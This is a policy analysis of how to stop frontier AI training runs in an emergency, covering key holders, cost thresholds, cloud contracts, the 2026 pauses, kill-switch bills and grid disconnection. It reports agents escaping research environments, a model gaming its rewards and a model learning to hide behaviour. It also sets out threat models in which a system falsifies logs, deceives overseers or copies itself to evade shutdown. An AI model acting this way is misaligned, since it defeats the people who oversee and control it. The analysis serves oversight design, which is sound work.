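A saboteur could misuse the power to halt a run immediately by claiming to be worried about safety. A company could instead let staff only request a halt, and have a compliance or risk team quickly review the request. Hastings-Woodhouse considers immediate authority more cautious, because some dangers may leave no time for a review, and expects that requiring senior approval after an hour would limit sabotage.

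The single contact is a weak point. If the contact can be reached nine times in ten, the chance assumed earlier for each key holder, then one halt in ten fails. A second, independent contact would reduce that to one in a hundred. In the invented job, the contact also has to reach three companies. Until two key holders sign an order for all the sites, the contact depends on each provider's agreement to accept unsigned local stops.

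### When a stop is worth its cost

An engineer with the authority to stop the run still has to decide whether to use it. The simplest rule is to stop if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the run will cause serious harm if it continues, H is the harm that the stop would avoid, and C is the cost of stopping.

Suppose the developer pays $2.50 per accelerator-hour, slightly less than the three dollars assumed so far, because it has a long contract. The job then costs $150,000 an hour. A false stop that lasts ten hours costs $1.5 million, so against a harm of $1 billion it is justified at any probability above

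p = 1.5 million / 1 billion = 0.15%

At three dollars per GPU-hour, the threshold is 0.18%. Real runs can be larger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained that model on more than 100,000 GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, those would cost at least $250,000 an hour, which would raise the threshold to at least 0.25%.

The length of the stop makes a much bigger difference. The last two rows use the lengths of OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

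| Length of stop | Cost if all 60,000 accelerators stand idle | Probability that justifies it against a $1 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150,000 | 0.015% |
| 10 hours | $1.5 million | 0.15% |
| 11 days | $39.6 million | 4% |
| 2 weeks | $50.4 million | 5% |

These figures support Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal. Almost any serious worry justifies an hour's halt, but a two-week halt requires evidence that one employee is unlikely to have. H also has to exclude harm that a stop can't prevent. If agents have already done nine-tenths of the harm, H falls to $100 million and the threshold for a ten-hour stop rises to 1.5%.

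### What the rule leaves out

Nobody can measure a probability of 0.15% during an emergency. Two careful engineers might look at the same alert and estimate 0.01% and 1%. If both estimates are equally credible, the rule should use their average, about 0.5%, which favours stopping.

OpenAI's rule for severe alerts doesn't depend on such an estimate. It requires a pause after 30 minutes unless the alarm has proved false. Pausing first and checking afterwards would be safer. For the hypothetical job, half an hour of idle machines and up to 10 minutes of lost work would cost at most $100,000, so pausing is worthwhile if the probability of a $1 billion harm is above 0.01%.

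Repeated false alarms are another problem. Suppose one alarm sounds each day and one in 500 is real. Under the rule, each alarm justifies a ten-hour stop, since 0.2% is above the 0.15% threshold. But over a 100-day run, the stops would take 1,000 hours and cost $150 million. Staff would probably mute the monitor or stop trusting it long before then. If they could clear each false alarm in an hour, the stops would cost only $15 million.

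Competition raises the cost of stopping. Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. By thezvi's figures, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. If each day's delay to the next model lost a tenth of that, a ten-hour stop would cost $7.6 million in sales on top of $1.5 million in computing, and the threshold would rise from 0.15% to 0.9%.

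A stop may also prevent less harm if a competitor keeps training. Ending the run still protects other companies from the run's own agents. But if the danger is what the finished model could do, a competitor may soon build one that can do the same. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as a promise to host evaluators whatever others do, but to slow down only along with the rest of the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

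The developer also pays the whole cost of a stop, while outsiders may suffer most of the harm. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the risk at which stopping is in its own interest is ten times too high. This is a reason to give people outside the company some of the authority to stop a run.

### What a provider may do

Cloud providers' contracts already allow them to suspend customers in some emergencies. Amazon's standard customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to third parties, or could expose Amazon to liability. Google Cloud's standard terms have allowed immediate suspension if Google reasonably believes that a customer's use could harm Google's network or other customers.

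Agents that attack another company from rented machines would probably meet Amazon's conditions for suspension, and Google's if the attack also endangered its own network or customers. A test showing that a model in training had gained a dangerous ability probably would not, because nothing would yet have threatened anyone's systems. The terms also allow the provider to suspend service but do not require it. Large AI developers negotiate their own contracts, most of which are confidential.

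A provider may not notice a reason to act. It sees any complaints and its own machines, power use and traffic, but doesn't normally read the customer's code or the model's output. Provider C, with a sixth of the accelerators, also sees only a small part of the run.

The provider's financial incentives depend on the contract. thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic has committed to about $450 billion of cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them noncancelable, including $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon "regardless of actual usage". Under such a contract, a stop costs the provider nothing at first, because it is paid the same whether the machines are training or idle. Other contracts are easier to leave. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes one in SpaceX's prospectus, for computing capacity at $1.25 billion a month, that either side can cancel.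 A provider with a contract like that might hesitate to anger its customer by stopping a run.

Google has conflicting interests because it sells computing to Anthropic, owns shares in it and trains competing models. If Google stopped an Anthropic training run, even with good reason, it could look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. Its investment also gives it a reason to hesitate.

A provider that stops a run by mistake faces fairly small claims. Standard cloud terms generally exclude lost profits and limit the provider's liability to the fees of the previous 12 months. For C, that limit would be $219 million, whereas a mistaken ten-hour stop of its site would waste $250,000 of machine time. A provider's liability for failing to stop a run is less certain. If the agents attacked another company, the limit wouldn't bind that company because it never signed the contract, and courts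 have little experience with such claims.

### Terms for three contracts

With three different contracts, A, B and C could respond to the same emergency in three ways. The developer could write the same terms into all of them before the run begins:

- Each provider carries out a correctly signed stop order within five minutes, without judging whether the order is wise.
- Each provider may stop its own site on its own evidence, such as an attack leaving its network, and tells the developer and the other providers at once.
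- A provider that stops its site in good faith owes no damages if the alarm turns out to be false.
- The developer pays for machines that stand idle under a signed order, and the provider gives up its fees for a stop that it ordered without evidence.
- No provider takes over work from a stopped site.
- At a provider that trains its own models, the staff who handle stops work separately from the model developers and tell them nothing about the customer's run.

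The third term matters more than any penalty for inaction. Suppose C had to pay $250,000 after every mistaken ten-hour stop, and stopping C's site could avoid the full $1 billion harm. Under the decision rule, C should stop at any probability above 0.025%. For that to be worthwhile for C, the contract would have to charge it about $1 billion for every stop it failed to make, which is more than four years of its fees. No provider is likely to sign such a contract. If an honest mistake costs C nothing, even a modest penalty for inaction gives it a reason to stop.

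### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but neither has publicly named the person or committee that decided. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause as a company decision, as does OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the restart. Anthropic describes its pause similarly.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly explains the decision. Forlini reports that it had committed the company to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can reverse it. The slowdown began before the formal announcement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that technical staff told a security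 conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security.

The September pause came after an agent accessed the internet without authorisation during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and the company made repairs before resuming training.

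| Company | What it paused | How long | What it did before resuming | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | two weeks | secured and tested its research environments, extended monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, same period | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | put new safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
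| OpenAI, September | reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | ran escape tests, fixed flaws, improved monitoring and shutdown systems | The Tribune |
| Anthropic, summer | higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | added a program that detects escape attempts | Anthropic |
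| Anthropic, date not given | pretraining of a new base model | more than a month | strengthened protection against theft of the weights | NDTV |

The last pause in the table delayed the start of a run. The others stopped only some work, and OpenAI continued smaller training jobs in August. The companies therefore probably lost less computing time than they would have in a full stop of the same length. However, the new safeguards continue to use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers.

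Some of Anthropic's conditions for resuming work were easier for an outsider to check than others. During its security effort in spring, the company required each team to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work. In October it cut live internet access from all internal evaluations of its agents. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, access will return when the company is confident that it can control and track the agents. The company itself will judge whether it has met that condition, while every week of delay costs it money.

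A run can also restart from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Three days of the hypothetical job would cost $10.8 million. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty fix to a misbehaving model can reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it, so the earlier checkpoint could be the better choice despite the expense.

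### Who holds the keys to a restart

No outside body is known to have approved any of these restarts. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, about three weeks later. The decision may have been right, but an outsider who doubted it could not have objected before it took effect.

In the invented job, two of five key holders can stop the run and four must agree to restart it, so the choice of holders determines whether outsiders have a say. The developer could give keys to its heads of safety and security and to one board member. The three providers could jointly choose a fourth holder, and an outside evaluator could be the fifth. The developer's holders could then stop the run on their own but would need at least one outsider's agreement to restart it. If the developer held a fourth key, it could restart the run without an outsider's agreement.

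The two outsiders could also keep a harmless run idle, at a cost of $3.6 million a day. They should therefore have to give written reasons, and the developer needs a way to appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. A similar panel for the training run could have the power to replace a key holder whose objection it found baseless.

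The evaluator should test the repairs before signing. After the pilot review by METR and Redwood, OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. An evaluator with a restart key could refuse to sign until it had repeated the attack and seen it fail.

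## What governments can order

Companies made every known decision to pause or restart training in 2026. A government power to overrule them would matter most if a developer refused to stop a dangerous run, but no US federal statute written for AI gives an official that power. Several bills would grant something close to it, and in June 2026 officials used an older law in a way that took finished models offline.

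### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before either OpenAI or Hugging Face had made the Hugging Face break-in public, so the sponsors did not draft it in response to the attack. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in two days before the bill was introduced.

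The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, or a product that includes such a system.
- It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

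Each covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The secretary could order any of the four actions after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, but would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. A covered incident occurs if somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, if the system conceals its abilities or actions from a monitor, or if control of the system is lost. One also occurs if the system does something its developer did not intend and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.

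The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, but it requires the company to do three things "as soon as practicable": preserve the weights and telemetry, notify operators and users, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks the confirmation by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence, as an emergency stop should. But the bill doesn't bar a restart, limit how long an order lasts or specify who may lift it. If a company ended its run, confirmed this and resumed a week later, a court would have to decide whether it had broken the order.

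A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The invented job could therefore stand idle for seven days before the developer got a reply, which would cost $25.2 million at the contract price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour. The developer would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

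Fines can reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The larger fine is more than four times the daily cost of running the hypothetical job, even at three dollars per accelerator-hour. But it is about a ninth of the $183 million a day that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, so a company with high hopes for its next model might prefer to pay. The secretary can also refer a violation to the attorney general, who can seek other relief in court.

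Another clause weakens the duty to keep a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a stop failed at provider C because a key had expired. The developer could replace the key the following week and face no penalty, even though training at C had continued through the emergency. Regular drills would reveal such a defect sooner, but the bill doesn't require them.

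### Whether the bill reaches a run in training

The bill's list of actions covers inference and user access but not training. A laboratory with nothing on sale falls outside the bill, however large its training runs. But most leading developers sell a model, so they are probably covered. Their duties apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", with no condition that the technology be on sale. On that reading, a developer would also have to be able to shut down an unreleased model, which could include ending its training.

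The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail. The bill calls its graduated measures "deployment corrections", and a half-trained model is hardly a system that the company has "developed". Even the wide reading leaves the first 23 days of the invented job uncovered, because at three dollars per accelerator-hour the job takes that long to pass $100 million of computing. The secretary could settle the question by rule, because the bill allows changes to both definitions.

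Even if the model is covered, the secretary has to find that an incident has occurred. The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (testing by simulated attack in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. The best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it would not have counted. The government could answer that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. The September incident is a clearer case, since it happened during training and the agent got around a restriction on its network access.

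The definition of loss of control is very broad, covering any scenario outside of testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A model that games its rewards, as one of Anthropic's did in February 2026, arguably meets that definition, so the secretary could act on it, even though such behaviour is common enough that developers deal with it routinely. But a test showing that a model in training can help design a weapon is not an incident, because nothing has happened yet, and the secretary would have to wait.

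A cloud provider that only rents out machines is not covered, because it doesn't operate the AI system or offer it to anyone. Some providers also sell their own or other companies' models and could be covered for those sales, but that would not let the secretary order them to end a customer's training run. In the hypothetical job, an order would go to the developer, which would have to stop the sites at A, B and C through its own accounts or contracts. The secretary could subpoena the providers' records afterwards to check whether the developer had done so.

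### The bill California vetoed

California nearly enacted a law that explicitly covered training. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of a covered model, the developer's operation of that model, and the operation of any derivatives the developer controls. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly and to write down the conditions under which it would do so.

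The bill also required anyone operating a large computing cluster, including cloud companies, to be able to promptly shut down all resources that a customer was using to train or run models. This is wider than an emergency stop for one run because it includes the customer's other models. The duty applied when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, which meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million.

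A run divided among several clouds could have stayed below that threshold. The hypothetical job in the table lasts 100 days, costs three dollars per accelerator-hour and averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each accelerator.

| Provider | Cost over 100 days | Operations | Above both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $216 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | just |
| B | $144 million | 0.7 × 10²⁶ | no |
| C | $72 million | 0.3 × 10²⁶ | no |
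| Whole job | $432 million | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | yes |

The developer would have had a duty covering the whole job, but B and C might have had none. A court could have read the threshold differently and asked whether the machines would be sufficient given more time. The definition of a cluster had a similar weakness because it covered only machines joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The three sites need about 13 gigabits per second between them, so each would have been a separate cluster.

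Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided when to use its shutdown switch, and no official could have ordered an emergency stop. California's attorney general could have sued a company that broke the law and asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

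A year later he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which does not require a shutdown switch. It applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks.

### Who should hold the switch

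The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave its use to the developer, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). As Kennedy describes it, the requirement applies only to models that are sold, so it probably would not cover a model still in training. It also provides no remedy if a developer refuses to use the switch.

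On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. A bill limited to training runs above a certain size would not cover Paul's examples, which are products already in use.

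A bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, would give the federal government far more control. It would ban superintelligent AI and, according to his office, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. The office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes an agency that would monitor leading systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would include training. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, whereas Lieu and Moran would have the company preserve the weights. Destroying the model in the invented job would require finding every copy at three providers, and would leave investigators with little to examine.

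| Bill | Who could order a stop | Reaches training? | Duty on cloud providers? | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | secretary of homeland security | doubtful | not for renting machines | introduced, 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | the developer | probably not | none reported | blocked in the Senate, 16 September 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | a new federal agency | yes | none reported | introduced in 2026 |
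| California's SB 1047 | the developer, or a court after a lawsuit | yes | yes | vetoed, 29 September 2024 |

Other bills deal with earlier stages of an emergency. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran had already introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June, which would make developers report safety incidents. Reports could alert officials to a danger sooner, but the 15-day period in the Kill Switch Act is far too long for that purpose.

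None of these federal bills looked close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes a mid-September Associated Press survey of Congress in which members of both parties expected no AI legislation to advance. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said that Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment". The public may be readier to act. In a poll from the same month, cited by Frazier, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

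### An export order that became a shutdown

The US government has already taken advanced AI models offline without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the models went offline worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the episode showed the government has enormous power but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

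The order concerned access to finished models, but similar controls could disrupt a training run. US export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. If an order covered an unfinished model, the developer might have to remove many of its engineers from the run and stop exchanging weights with sites abroad. Neither measure would end the computation, and the run could become more dangerous without its usual engineers.

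An order to bar one group of users can turn into a global shutdown if the company can't separate that group from the rest. Similarly, if a developer's records don't distinguish one training run from another, an order to stop a single run could end all of the developer's work at a provider.

### Powers in Europe

European Union law focuses on the sale of models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

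These powers would do little to stop the invented job, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The act does require the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations. At the speed assumed above, the job would reach that threshold in about five days. The Commission might therefore know about the run for most of its 100 days without clear power to end it. It could still threaten to keep the finished model off the market, which would give the developer a financial reason to cooperate.

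Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate most data centres above one megawatt and let a minister give regulated companies directions when a threat to their systems endangers national security. All three sites of the invented job exceed that size. If one were in Britain, the minister could direct the provider itself, which the US proposals don't allow. But the bill is aimed at cyberattacks and outages, and a dangerous model on a secure, working computer system might not meet the test.

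### Cutting the electricity

A government that can't get a company to act might try to cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, concludes that US officials could not do this quickly within the law. The study covers only US authority and only sites that serve models to users, not training runs. But it places a power cut last in a sequence of six escalating responses, most of which also apply to training.

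| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail, according to Colgan and colleagues | In the invented job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | developer, deployer | the system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | much the same |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, revoked credentials | developer, cloud provider | the agent has credentials that no human knows about | three providers have to act |
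| 3. Shutdown of the model | developer | copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | copies of the checkpoint may exist elsewhere |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | data-centre operator | the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | needed at three sites |
| 5. Forced network disconnection | internet carriers and exchanges, building operators | many parties have to act, and one missed path is enough | each site can go on training alone |
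| 6. Disconnection from the grid | utility, grid operator, government | backup power takes over, or the agent uses machines abroad | both apply if C is abroad |

Officials would use the last response only if the earlier ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues list four ways this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system is using the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. They stress that a capable system might cause several of these failures at once, by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown or by falsifying the logs they rely on.

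Colgan and colleagues give the example of an agent that a mid-sized company has built on a licensed model and runs in rented space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The model's developer has no control over the hardware, and the company sees only false logs. This is a moderate emergency on identifiable machines. In a much larger emergency, they expect that people might disregard the legal obstacles.

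The law is the main difficulty. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the rules for the American grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. The best-known emergency clause in federal electricity law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is close to the opposite of a disconnection power, since it lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver power in a shortage. Officials could eventually get a court order, but the AI agent might copy itself to other machines first.

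Even a prompt order to cut grid power might not stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and continued on backup power. Two incidents in Virginia fit that description, described in a Wall Street Journal account that alchristie reposts in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. About 70 data centres disconnected from the grid in July 2024, and about 40 more in February 2025, when high-voltage lines failed. In the second incident, equipment that detects disturbances switched the data centres to backup power automatically, and it would register a deliberate cut as another disturbance.

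Large data centres often store enough generator fuel for a day or more. If C had enough for 24 hours, its 10,000 accelerators could do another 240,000 accelerator-hours of training after the utility cut the power, as much as the whole job does in four hours. The utility doesn't control C's generators, so officials would have to send someone into the building to shut them down, and that person could switch off the accelerators instead.

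A sudden cut can also harm the grid, which has to keep supply and demand in balance. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the US grid, issued a high-level warning in May 2026 about data centres that disconnect abruptly. In each of the Virginia incidents, demand fell by less than 2,000 megawatts, and the regional operator coped. A manager there said he was worried about losses of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. The invented job uses 90 megawatts across its three sites, so the grid could easily absorb its disconnection. Cutting off several of the largest AI sites at once would need preparation with the grid operator.

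Training sites are easier to find than the sites in the Brown study. Colgan and colleagues point out that serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the places that can serve one are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. The sites of a rented training run appear in contracts and bills, and C alone uses 15 megawatts. This removes the obstacle of finding the sites, but backup power and slow courts remain. For training, a law that let officials order the provider to switch off its machines would be more useful than new authority over utilities.

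### If provider C is in another country

Suppose provider C's data centre is abroad. If the developer obeys a US order, it can stop the work at C through its own account from anywhere, so the border hardly matters. If the developer refuses, or an intruder has taken over its account, the government's options depend on who owns C and which country its machines are in.

| Owner of C | Location of machines | What the US government could try |
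|---|---|---|
| American company | abroad | an order to the parent company, though local law might forbid it to comply |
| foreign company | United States | a court order enforced at the site |
| foreign company | abroad | a request to the other government |

A request to another government is slow unless the two governments have prepared for it. Requests under treaties on legal assistance in criminal cases usually take months. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to keep a contact point open around the clock. Those contacts help investigators preserve data, collect evidence and locate suspects, but the treaty was not written for stopping a training run in another country. A foreign government may also doubt the evidence or want the model for itself.

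Export controls and sanctions restrict transfers and payments between the countries. If the Commerce Department barred the developer from sending C any more weights, C would drop out of the exchange with A and B, but it would still have a full copy of the model and could train it alone at a sixth of the job's original speed. Sanctions could stop the developer's payments, but a missed payment would not by itself shut down C's machines. These tools penalize a provider for continuing and take effect over weeks.

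Leases would let a US court stop a foreign provider through a domestic order. If C's machines may run only while an issuer in the United States renews their permission, a US court can order the issuer to stop renewing it. C would then stop within about two minutes, even if its own government had not responded. This works only if C has agreed to the arrangement and its timer works. C's government might object to a foreign court having that much control over a domestic company, especially if the same machines also served local customers. It might accept a lease that covered only this run, or ask for an issuer of its own. But if either issuer could renew alone, both governments would have to act to stop C.

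A contract clause that requires C to obey any correctly signed stop order can serve some of the same purpose, whichever country the signers live in. The US government could make such a clause a condition for training large models abroad. C's government could still forbid it to comply, but C would no longer have to wait months for official permission to act.

The government of the country that hosts C could also end the work there on its own authority, and the rest of the job would continue at five-sixths of its speed. It could also seize the 14-terabyte checkpoint at C. Each country that hosts a site can stop part of the run and, if every site holds a full copy, take the whole model. A developer that wants to limit this risk has to decide which countries to use before it compares prices.

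### For and against state control

Supporters of letting governments order a shutdown first argue that companies may be unable or unwilling to stop on their own. Representative Lieu's office quotes one supporter of the bill as saying that no law ensures developers of the most powerful systems can shut one down if it malfunctions or escapes control. Mark Beall, head of the AI Policy Network, a lobby group, adds that reliable controls would help American developers win customers, just as brakes allow cars to go fast.

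The better argument for government orders is that the cost of stopping and the fear of falling behind competitors can keep a developer training when it should stop. A government can remove that fear by stopping several companies at once, which no contract between private companies can do. It can also protect a provider from being sued for stopping a customer's run.

A government's power to order a shutdown would help much less in a fast emergency. Suppose the secretary of homeland security took six hours to learn of an incident, consult the other officials and sign an order. In that time, the hypothetical job would use 360,000 accelerator-hours, and a thief using the training connection could copy the low-precision weights 18 times. A government order probably would not have shortened the two and a half hours that OpenAI took to end its run in September 2026. Officials are more useful in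 a dispute that lasts days, when a company has seen the evidence and refuses to act.

An official can also be wrong, and is likely to know less about the model than anyone in the company. The cost of an error depends on how long the order lasts. Getting an answer under the Kill Switch Act may take seven days, and a stop of that length costs $25.2 million. If the harm to be prevented is $1 billion, the stop is worthwhile only if the probability of that harm is above 2.5%. An order that expired after one day would cost $3.6 million and be worthwhile if the probability were above 0.36%. Congress could therefore let the secretary act on weak evidence for a day and require stronger evidence to extend the order. When an order expires, the decision should return to the key holders, and the run should not restart automatically.

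The risk of political abuse is harder to estimate. A president could use the power against a laboratory whose owner had criticised him, or to help a rival with better connections. The June export order shows that officials can already take models offline without a published standard, so a statute with clear conditions would be an improvement in that respect. The Kill Switch Act limits the power by requiring an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But its definition of loss of control is so broad that a hostile official could probably find an incident at any laboratory. Requiring a court's approval to extend a shutdown beyond the first day or two would be a stronger check.

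Officials might also want a run to continue. The US government buys AI for its armed forces, and the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give priority to defence contracts. A government with a role in stopping runs could come to expect a role in restarting them. The rules for key holders suggest a limit on that role. A government order could stop a run, but restarting it would still require four of the five key holders to agree.

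Critics also regard a compulsory switch as a security hole. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, compares it to a 1993 American plan for encryption chips that the government could access. A researcher found a flaw in the design the following year, and the plan failed. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar claim in its headline and describes the bill as a response to science fiction.

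The comparison is weaker for a training run because a thief with a stop key could only halt training, at a cost the developer can estimate in advance, and could not read private messages as a thief with access to the Clipper system could have. The danger would be greater if one government key could stop every laboratory's runs at once. Using a separate key for each run would prevent that, as would having the government send the order to the key holders instead of holding a key itself.

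Disruption is a strong objection to switching off a model in service. IT Brew warns that critical services may rely on the model, and quotes Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security, who compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally. A shutdown order could harm a hospital that uses the model to read scans, for example. Congress has mostly written its proposals for deployed models. A power limited to unreleased models in training would be easier to justify because it would interrupt only the developer, its providers and their staff.
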